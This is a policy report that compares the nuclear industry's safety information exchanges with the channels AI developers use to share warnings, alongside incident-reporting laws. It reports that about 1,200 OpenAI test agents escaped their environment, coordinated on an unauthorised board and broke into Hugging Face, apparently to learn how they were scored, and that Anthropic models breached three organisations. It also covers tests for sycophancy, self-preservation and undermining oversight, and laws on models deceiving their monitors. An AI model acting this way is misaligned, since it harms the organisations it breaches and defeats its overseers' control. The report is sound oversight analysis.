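Neither study measures the effect of sharing. INPO served every reactor, sold or unsold, so the year effect includes any improvement it produced. Hausman recognised that sharing could also distort the comparison between sold and unsold reactors. If the new owners found better ways to run a plant and INPO passed them on, the unsold reactors would have improved too, and the gap between the groups would understate the effect of the sales. She could not test for this, but she did look for sharing within companies that owned both kinds of plant. She generally found no effect, although serious enforcement actions fell at those companies' unsold plants.

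The study still offers some evidence on whether competition endangers an exchange of this kind. Half of the American reactors passed to companies that competed on price, and there is no sign that safety got worse. In an article for general readers, Hausman (2014) warned that this result depends heavily on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, and that it might not hold at a plant about to close for good. The study did not examine whether the competing owners shared less with each other.

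### Davis-Besse in 2002

Workers discovered the cavity in Davis-Besse's reactor lid during repairs in March 2002. The lid was more than 15 centimetres thick, but at that spot the acid had left only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, but it had been doing so alone for some time. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped. NRC analysts later estimated the chance of core damage during the year before the discovery at about 6 in 1,000.

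Pressurised-water reactors have boric acid in their cooling water because boron absorbs neutrons. When the water leaks onto a hot surface, it evaporates and leaves the acid behind. The industry had known for years that the acid could damage steel, and plants like Davis-Besse had received several warnings.

| Year | What happened | What Davis-Besse could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Staff at Turkey Point in Florida found more than 500 pounds of boric acid crystals on the reactor's lid, with corroded parts | Acid can collect on the lid and attack it |
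| 1988 | The NRC wrote to all operators of pressurised-water reactors about boric acid corrosion | Plants need a programme to find small leaks and check the steel around them |
| 1991 | A tube passing through the lid leaked at Bugey in France | These tubes can crack |
| 2001 | Staff at Oconee in South Carolina, which has reactors from the same manufacturer, found more dangerous cracks; the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect by the end of the year | Davis-Besse was among the plants that needed to look soon |

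The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. During the 2000 refuelling, FirstEnergy's staff had seen rust-coloured acid on the reactor's lid and had not cleaned all of it off. They blamed known leaks from joints higher up, which they thought were minor. Filters on a radiation monitor inside the building had also been clogging with acid and rust. Operators at Three Mile Island had made a similar mistake in March 1979, when they explained away signs that the relief valve was stuck open.

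The NRC's task force concluded in September 2002 that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to review, assess and follow up relevant operating experience. The lessons had reached Davis-Besse, which even had a programme for boric acid corrosion, as the 1988 letter required. The failure came at the last step, when somebody should have compared the warning with the condition of the plant and insisted on an answer.

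The NRC had been relying on indicators to report to Congress that the industry's safety was not declining. The national scram rate in fiscal 2002, the year of the discovery, was the lowest since at least 1999. INPO has not published the plant's grade. On its two-year schedule, its evaluators would have visited more than once while the acid was collecting, but the lid kept corroding. They may never have seen the lid, which is accessible only when the reactor is shut down. In 2003 INPO began visiting plants to look for leaks and corrosion, which suggests that it considered its earlier checks inadequate.

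### Blayais and Fukushima

On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm pushed water from the Gironde estuary over the dykes of the Blayais plant, near Bordeaux. Water ran through underground passages into the basements of two reactors and disabled some of their emergency pumps. One reactor also lost half of the pumps that supply its essential cooling water. The remaining equipment was enough to prevent fuel damage. The near miss showed that a flood at any plant beside water can disable a safety system and its backup together if both are in the basement.

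The owner, Électricité de France, raised the dykes, sealed openings and re-examined the flood risk at its other plants. Regulators and operators abroad learned of the event, and several European countries also strengthened their defences. Five years later, in December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of the Madras plant in India, which gave operators a second example of flooding at a nuclear plant.

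On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. Its emergency diesel generators started, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site. Most of the generators and electrical switchboards were in basements. Three reactors lost cooling and melted. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept working and helped save two other reactors.

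Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner, had the information. A commission of the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that the company and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. In 2008 the company's own engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. James Acton and Mark Hibbs, in a 2012 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the accident was preventable and that Japan could have made the kind of improvements that European plants made after Blayais. They wrote with hindsight, and the engineers' calculation was uncertain. A higher sea wall would have been expensive, but cheaper measures, such as watertight doors or a generator on higher ground, would have made sense even for a company that doubted the calculation.

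WANO had done little about this kind of hazard. Its programmes concerned how people ran their plants, and reviewers did not check whether a sea wall was high enough. After the accident, its members set up a commission under Tom Mitchell, whose recommendations led to twelve projects, including work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, spent fuel storage, plant design and early notice of events. The project to grade plants was one of the hardest to agree on. In its 2014 report, WANO called grading "a cultural shift" that depended on members' trust.

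The reforms made WANO's peer reviews more frequent. Its teams had carried out 618 since 1992, an average of about 27 a year, and in 2014 they carried out 46. Every operating unit was due for a review between October 2015 and October 2019, and after that at least every four years instead of every six. All members agreed to have their company headquarters reviewed by the end of 2017. WANO also set up a database to track how members carry out the recommendations in SOERs, which its review teams began using to decide what to examine.

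WANO acknowledged that some of the weaknesses found in a 2012 assessment of its organisation still needed attention in 2014, when a team revisited every regional centre and the London office. About 72 per cent of the Atlanta centre's support missions in 2014 dealt with problems that a peer review had found, compared with only 34 per cent at the Tokyo centre, to which the Japanese operators belong. Members' performance on WANO's own indicators changed little from 2013 to 2014.

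No reactor has melted down since 2011, but that is weak evidence that the reforms worked. By 2011, commercial plants had run for some 14,500 reactor-years and had three accidents that destroyed a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, counting Fukushima as one. That is one in about 4,800 reactor-years. The world's 440 or so reactors have since added roughly 6,800 reactor-years. If the risk had stayed the same, the expected number of accidents over that period would be about 1.4, and the chance of none would be about one in four (e^(−1.4)).

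### Events that recur

Researchers can also ask how often plants repeat one another's mistakes. Expert groups at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency published studies of these recurring events in 1999 and 2003. They counted an event as recurring if it closely resembled an earlier one, had similar causes, and corrective action after the earlier one had been missing, inadequate or late. The studies therefore cover only failures to learn. They cannot give a success rate, because nobody can list the events that warnings prevented.

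In July 1992 a safety valve opened at the Barsebäck nuclear plant in Sweden, and the escaping steam tore insulation off nearby pipes. The debris began to clog the strainers that filter water for the emergency pumps. Regulators and operators in many countries took notice, and the NRC warned American plants. In September 1995 a safety valve opened at Limerick in Pennsylvania, and a pump began to lose suction because fibres and sludge had blocked its strainer. This debris came from a different source, which may be why the earlier warnings had not led staff to find it. American plants with boiling water reactors later fitted much larger strainers.

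Regulators have examined their own role in sharing operating experience. The NEA's *The Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2008) reviewed how countries exchange lessons, in consultation with INPO and WANO. It treated a working national system as a condition for learning from abroad. The NEA's *Current Status of the National Operating Experience Feedback Programmes* (2009) then described those systems in 14 countries. Canadian inspectors check that lessons have reached the right groups within the utility. In Finland, which had four reactors and a regulator with about 350 staff, nobody at the regulator worked full-time on operating experience until January 2009. This was at odds with Finland's strategy for 2007 to 2011, whose aim was that "risks identified anywhere can be controlled efficiently everywhere".

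In 2014 WANO's analysts compared its two main sources, the weaknesses found by peer review teams and the causes given in event reports, and found the same problems in several areas. WANO used these findings to plan its support for members but did not name the problems in its public report. The feedwater systems and main transformers behind the recent rise in American scrams were also long known to cause trouble. Some problems will inevitably recur, since equipment ages and new staff replace those who remember the last event. When a transformer fails for a reason described in an old report, that is a clearer sign that the plant has not learned.

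### Copies in other industries

Other industries have set up bodies with similar aims, and because some companies stayed outside them, researchers can compare members with non-members, which they cannot do in the nuclear industry. The best-studied example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Canadian companies began it in 1985, the year after a gas leak from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, and the American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. At first companies reported their own progress, outsiders did not verify it, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

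In a 2000 article in the *Academy of Management Journal*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They used the American government's public inventory of toxic releases to compare members' plants with other chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. This finding is relevant to any exchange among AI developers that relies on pledges.

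Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for differences between the companies that joined Responsible Care and those that did not. One found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants, weighted by toxicity. The other found that the programme had reduced accidents by about two-thirds. Both could be right, because an explosion damages a company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people, so a member has more reason to take advice about preventing explosions. In 1988 Responsible Care was roughly what INPO would have been with written standards but no evaluators, grades or insurer behind it. The association later required outside certification, but King and Lenox's data predate that change.

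The oil industry had INPO as a model. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the investigating commission recommended a safety institute run by the industry. It warned against placing the institute within the American Petroleum Institute, because that group lobbies for the industry. But in 2011 the companies founded the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

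The Center accredits the auditors who check companies' safety management systems, collects incident data from its members and publishes the combined results with some of the lessons. Federal rules require offshore operators to have such a system and to have it audited, which gives the Center's work some legal backing. But the Center does not send peers to spend two weeks evaluating and grading a rig, chief executives do not meet to hear how each company did, and no insurer requires membership as NEIL does. Offshore companies also compete for drilling leases, so they have more reason to withhold information from one another than the utilities of 1979 did.

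Nobody seems to have tested the Center's effect the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care's. The government reorganised its offshore regulator and tightened the drilling rules in the same years, so a fall in accidents would be as hard to attribute to any one cause as the fall in scrams after Three Mile Island. The Center's figures come from its own members, and blowouts like the one in 2010 are too rare for a few years without one to be much evidence about the risk of another.

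## What AI developers already share with one another

Frontier developers compete more directly than offshore drillers do, because they sell similar products to the same customers, but they have begun to warn one another about some dangers. Six of them share information privately under an agreement signed in 2025, and that summer two of them tested each other's models. In August 2026 a wider group of technology companies proposed an exchange for failures of AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with little human help. Some laws now also require developers to report, but to government officials rather than to one another.

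### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation that AI developers founded in July 2023 and fund. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of them signed an agreement to share information about dangers unique to frontier AI, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Experts and lawyers from the companies had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections. Earlier, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules), the forum made sure that researchers at the other companies heard about them.

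The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model and who might be behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", which could cause harm on a large scale. The forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act autonomously.

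The third kind comes closest to an early-warning finding. But if testers catch a model hiding what it can do, they have found a dangerous tendency, and the agreement has no category for tendencies. They could probably report it as a flaw or under autonomy, but they would have to decide that for themselves. INPO's 1982 screening sheet avoided this problem because its criteria also covered how an event had unfolded and whether it had surprised the engineers.

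The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the nine purposes for which a member company may use information from another member.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Detect attacks better and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change its training to close a known safety gap, for example with artificial data |
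| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Spot anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
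| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

INPO has a similar rule against using its information for competitive advantage, but such a rule is harder to keep in AI. If a developer warns that a new training method gave its model unexpected skill at hacking, its rivals also learn that the method works. Their staff cannot forget this when they return to their own work, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the staff had used it.

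The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that the forum's members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to produce guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the forum added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

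Outsiders cannot check most of this. They can see who signed the agreement and what it covers, but the forum has not said how many reports members have shared, how many each of the six companies sent, or what any company changed as a result. The forum wrote that members had shared the information the agreement covers, which would include capabilities of concern, but all of its specific examples are weaknesses and defences. Those are easier to share, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others and reveals little about how the developer built the model. WANO also keeps its members' reports private, but it published the total for 2014, and the forum could publish its own total without exposing any member.

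The forum also has not published a deadline for passing on warnings or a procedure for screening reports the way INPO's engineers did. It brings together the teams at each company that work on a given risk, and they evidently judge for themselves what is important. Nobody outside a company appears to check whether it has acted on what it learned.

### Near misses and voluntary channels

The May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information continuously and in several directions, and only if they trust one another. Incident reports go one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria. The brief recommends leaving near misses and precursors to voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty could overwhelm authorities with minor reports and make companies wary of mentioning early signs. It also warns that companies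 will share less with one another if taking part in an exchange can create a duty to report.

INPO also credits privacy for the candour of plant staff, which supports part of this argument. But utilities still volunteered more information when the law required them to file Licensee Event Reports, many of them about events that had done no damage. The forum's members prefer voluntary channels, which is unsurprising because they would have to comply with any such legal duty.

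Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, made a similar argument to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives in June 2026. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, which he thought would be slower. He also wanted clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency. INPO and the NRC spent eight years in court over that last question. His advice favours the forum, which runs one of the existing channels. He also said that policymakers had known relatively little about the steady rise in models' cyber capabilities, which suggests that those channels had not been informing them well.

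The forum's six member companies do not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer. In Rees's terms, the six are hostages of developers with whom they share nothing. In February the forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May, and it has not said who will join or when. The forum also falls short on independence, though it has a policy against lobbying, unlike the trade group that houses the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety.

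### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. Anthropic's researchers placed OpenAI's models in simulated situations with some of the safeguards around them switched off. They looked for sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), attempts at self-preservation or whistleblowing, and willingness to help people do harm. They also tested whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight.

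Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models the two companies tested seemed seriously misaligned, but some were too helpful to people with bad intentions. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reported that both companies' reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4.1. These included o4-mini, so a model can apparently resist jailbreaks and still comply with an undisguised harmful request, and testers need to try both.

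The tests covered only models that customers were already using, so they could not warn of problems before a release. Each company chose tests it had developed mainly for its own models, so a rival's model might score badly for reasons unrelated to safety. The results also became outdated quickly. OpenAI (2025) noted that it had since launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on problems such as sycophancy. Anthropic had no role in checking whether OpenAI had fixed the problems that Anthropic's testers found.

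The exercise was still more open than an INPO evaluation, because anyone could read about the problems each company found in the other's models. It also showed that rivals could criticise each other publicly without damaging their relationship. But testing in pairs does not scale well. Six companies would need 15 agreements, one for each pair, and each company would have to test five rivals' models.

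In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had later come close to a more formal arrangement. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, a binding contract would have let each company send test prompts to the other's commercial models through the ordinary programming interface, but neither could have kept the data it collected.

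Rai described the negotiations as still under way. Two days later, Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage but then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan was relying on a podcast's summary of the reporting, but the word "neared" in the original headline fits his account better than Rai's. OpenAI was still working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), and the three were planning a joint standards body.

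Ehsan suggested two reasons why such a deal is hard to sign. The first is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. A company that tests a rival's model collects the kind of answers it would need to do this. The ban on keeping data deals with this risk, but if it also covers the findings, testers cannot search old results for patterns the way INPO did.

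The second reason is liability. If a rival warns a company in writing about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, an injured person can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan concluded that voluntary testing is unstable, since the first company to sign up acquires a record of warnings that a company staying out avoids. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a company's internal tests create such records too. Liability may also make warnings effective, since a company that fears being sued for ignoring one has a reason to act on it.

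### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the foundation, which supports open-source software, worked on the draft with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. They invited developers, users of agents, cloud providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Governments could attend as observers but would have no control.

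The proposal mainly concerns security. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report any case in which an AI system gets into another organisation's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it should not. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of what the agent did and the passwords or permissions it held. If a member had thought the agent was in a simulation, the draft would count that as an explanation of the event but still require a report.

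Near misses may turn out to be the most useful information to share. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said that nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. Other organisations running similar agents would want to know about them. Krell added that the usual channels for reporting software flaws do not suit such cases, because an agent's misbehaviour may not come from a single bug and there may be no patch to issue.

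The draft also sets deadlines, which the forum's agreement appears to lack.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisation affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, if security, the law and the investigation allow |
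| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The first confidential report would be due much sooner than the 60 days that American nuclear plants have to file a Licensee Event Report. The Frontier Model Forum warned in its brief that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports. SAFE would reduce this problem much as INPO did, by asking for a short notice first and a fuller account later.

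SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents and publish recommendations. It could also publish tests and detection rules that others can run themselves, which would be easier to apply than written lessons. But the proposal does not seem to include evaluators like INPO's. Members would report on their own repairs after 90 days, and it is not clear who would check that the repairs had been made.

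The drafters modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others in American aviation confidentially report mistakes and near misses to NASA. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, questioned the comparison in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He had once flown into restricted airspace, believing he had clearance, after another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out. He was willing to report himself because NASA could not punish him, protected his identity and offered him limited immunity for an unintended violation.

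SAFE has no comparable safe harbour. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* noted that the draft leaves regulators and injured parties with all their legal rights, so the records a member preserves to help others could also help someone sue it. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been little pushback and that people wanted to share. Security teams routinely exchange information about attackers, but those reports describe what somebody else did to the company. Under SAFE, a company would be describing what its own agent did to somebody else, and its lawyers are likely to treat that differently.

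Accascina also objected that a system built by organisations near the leading AI markets would reflect their concerns, and he wanted public institutions to help define incidents before the founders' categories became fixed. He asked who publication had to be "safe" for, since a company might call a report too dangerous to publish when it was only embarrassing. He proposed keeping individual reports confidential and publishing the lessons, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the company could review. INPO keeps even most of its lessons confidential, so he was asking for more openness than nuclear operators provide.

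A reader, Justin Flores, replied that lawmakers would be unlikely to offer immunity after a summer of failures. He added that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray without the pilot reporting it, but outsiders usually learn of an AI failure only when a company chooses to disclose it. Accascina accepted the point but said SAFE would at least give everyone a common record.

In early September 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as an open request for comments, and SAFE does not seem to have begun collecting reports. The alliance includes many companies that build or use agents, among them Amazon and, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, SpaceXAI. Unlike the forum, it does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, as Cybersecurity Dive pointed out, although their agents had caused the incidents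 that made SAFE seem urgent.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-known of those incidents happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026).

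Other developers learned the details from published reports. On 26 August, OpenAI and two non-profit research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released their accounts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR judged was mainly an effort to work out how the evaluation was scored. Any developer that runs many agents at once could read this and check whether its own test agents can reach the internet or one another.

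INPO has no close equivalent to this openness. The outside investigation also made it harder for OpenAI to blame a simple technical fault. But METR and Redwood presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to see its records, and another company might refuse to cooperate.

Early news of OpenAI's failure may have helped Anthropic before the detailed reports appeared. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Flores claimed in his comment that Anthropic had looked through its logs only after OpenAI's disclosure, which he dated to 21 July. He gave no source, but the dates fit his claim. If he is right, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own failure within about nine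 days.

### What a standing exchange would have added

The channels differ most in who can read the results and least in who checks what happens next.

| | Forum agreement | 2025 cross-tests | SAFE (proposed) | Hugging Face reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Any organisation that builds, runs or studies AI agents | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
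| What they share | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Test results on public models | Agent incidents and some near misses | Accounts of one incident |
| How fast | No public deadline | Within about three months | First report in four business days | 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents |
| Who analyses it | The companies and the forum | Each company, for the other's models | SAFE | OpenAI and two outside organisations |
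| Who can read it | Members | Everyone | Members, with some lessons public | Everyone |
| Who checks the follow-up | Apparently nobody | Nobody | Members report on themselves | No outside body with authority |

The breaches at Anthropic since April were precursors of the one at Hugging Face, much as Davis-Besse was a precursor of Three Mile Island. If Anthropic had noticed the first breach and reported it to an exchange, OpenAI might have had up to three months to tighten its own tests. Engineers had understood the danger at Davis-Besse, but Anthropic may not have known that anything had happened. An exchange can only pass on what its members have noticed, so it would also have had to require them to search their test records.

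An exchange could also have sent out technical detail sooner. If SAFE's deadlines had applied from 20 July, OpenAI would have owed a first confidential report by 24 July and a public one by 19 August. The actual reports appeared a week after the second date, so the main gain would have been the confidential report, which would have come a month earlier, while other developers were presumably still running similar tests. The forum's agreement may already have served this purpose, since its third category covers a model's ability to act autonomously. The forum does not appear to have said whether OpenAI used the agreement, and Hugging Face, the victim, is not a member of the forum.

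INPO would have gone further than an alert. It would probably have issued a report with recommendations, such as searching past tests for similar behaviour and confirming that agents cannot reach live systems, and it would later have checked each member's response. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July shows that such a search could find something. Without an exchange, nobody was responsible for asking every other developer to search, or for tracking which ones had not replied.

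If a closed exchange had let OpenAI satisfy its rivals with a confidential report, OpenAI would have had less reason to publish a detailed one, and universities and small developers might never have learned what went wrong. Accascina's rule that reports stay confidential and lessons become public would guard against this if the exchange, rather than the company involved, decided what to publish.

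Rai reported that OpenAI has since indicated it would support independent evaluators with the kind of access its employees have. Such evaluators could check whether OpenAI has repaired its own test environments, but they would not know whether Google or Meta had read the August reports and changed anything.

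## What AI developers must report to governments

The owner of an American nuclear plant must send the NRC a Licensee Event Report after any event on the federal list, and the public can read that report. Anything the owner chooses to tell INPO is in addition to this legal duty. AI developers now have reporting duties in California and the European Union, and New York's begin in January 2027. But these laws mostly require reports only after serious harm, and officials keep the reports largely confidential.

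### Reportable incidents in three laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". Most of the events that count as one involve casualties, such as a death or injury that occurs because the developer lost control of a model or because an intruder gained access to its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves). Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the Act uses that term only for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.

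A developer must report only one kind of incident in which no one is harmed. In this kind, a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to report deception that happened in a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could warn officials of a danger before anyone is hurt, but the Act does not require the state to pass the warning on to other developers.

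The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. Amendments negotiated with the governor replaced this definition with one close to California's, though the Act kept a shorter reporting deadline.

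Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires only that these providers report "without undue delay". A code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply sets deadlines ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it had only the Act's general wording to follow.

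| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
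| What other developers see | An annual summary without names, from 2027 | Whatever the new office puts in its annual reports | Nothing routinely |

All these deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches its models had made since April only at the end of July.

A reporting threshold based on harm would have excluded the nuclear industry's most useful warning, the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. Nobody was hurt and the plant suffered no serious damage, so a law like California's would not have required a report. Even the accident at Three Mile Island would probably have qualified only because it cost more than $1 billion. The NRC, by contrast, requires reports of conditions that leave a plant less safe than its licence assumes, even if no harm follows.

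### The gaps after Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for half a year. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Zaheed Kara, September 2026). This is unsurprising given the Act's wording. The breach injured nobody, and the deception criterion would have required the state to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

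OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share lessons routinely across the industry. GovAI pointed out that the public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, so Kara concluded that the rules were failing both to bring incidents to light and to help others learn from them.

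His brief makes seven recommendations. The nuclear industry already has a counterpart to most of them.

| What the brief recommends | Nearest nuclear practice |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | The NRC's list includes many events that did no harm |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Plants must report events even when the reactor is shut down |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | INPO sent its own team to the plant after a major event |
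| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer | None needed, since nobody doubts whose reactor it is |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators of Three Mile Island relied on charts and computer logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | The NRC is more lenient about violations that utilities find themselves |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons across the industry | INPO's recommendations and site visits |

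AI incidents can be hard to trace to a developer, a problem nuclear regulators never had. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A victim that cannot tell whose agent attacked it does not know whom to warn, and the developer may never learn that it has something to report.

The recommendation on near misses is the most disputed. The Frontier Model Forum said in its May brief that it would leave them to voluntary channels to protect candour. Kara would combine a duty to report them with a safe harbour. The safe harbour makes sense even though reporting would be mandatory, because a law can compel a company to say that an event happened much more easily than it can compel a frank account of why, as INPO found with Licensee Event Reports.

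A safe harbour could also let a careless company escape the consequences of its negligence, which may be why the brief proposes only to pilot the idea. A narrow version could protect what a company tells investigators while leaving it liable for what its agents did.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

The federal government issued its own definitions a month after the brief, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, the government's standards institute, published it with the NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The document uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to change the term, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

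The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that maintain human oversight. The actions count whether or not they affect anyone outside the company, and whether they happen in development, testing or use. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident, although one was about to happen or could reasonably have been foreseen.

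These definitions would cover the breach of Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover. They would also cover agents that escaped from a test environment and did nothing further, and probably agents that tried to escape and nearly succeeded. But they would not cover an agent that misbehaves because an attacker planted hidden instructions in its input, since NIST, NSA and CISA treat its actions as instructed.

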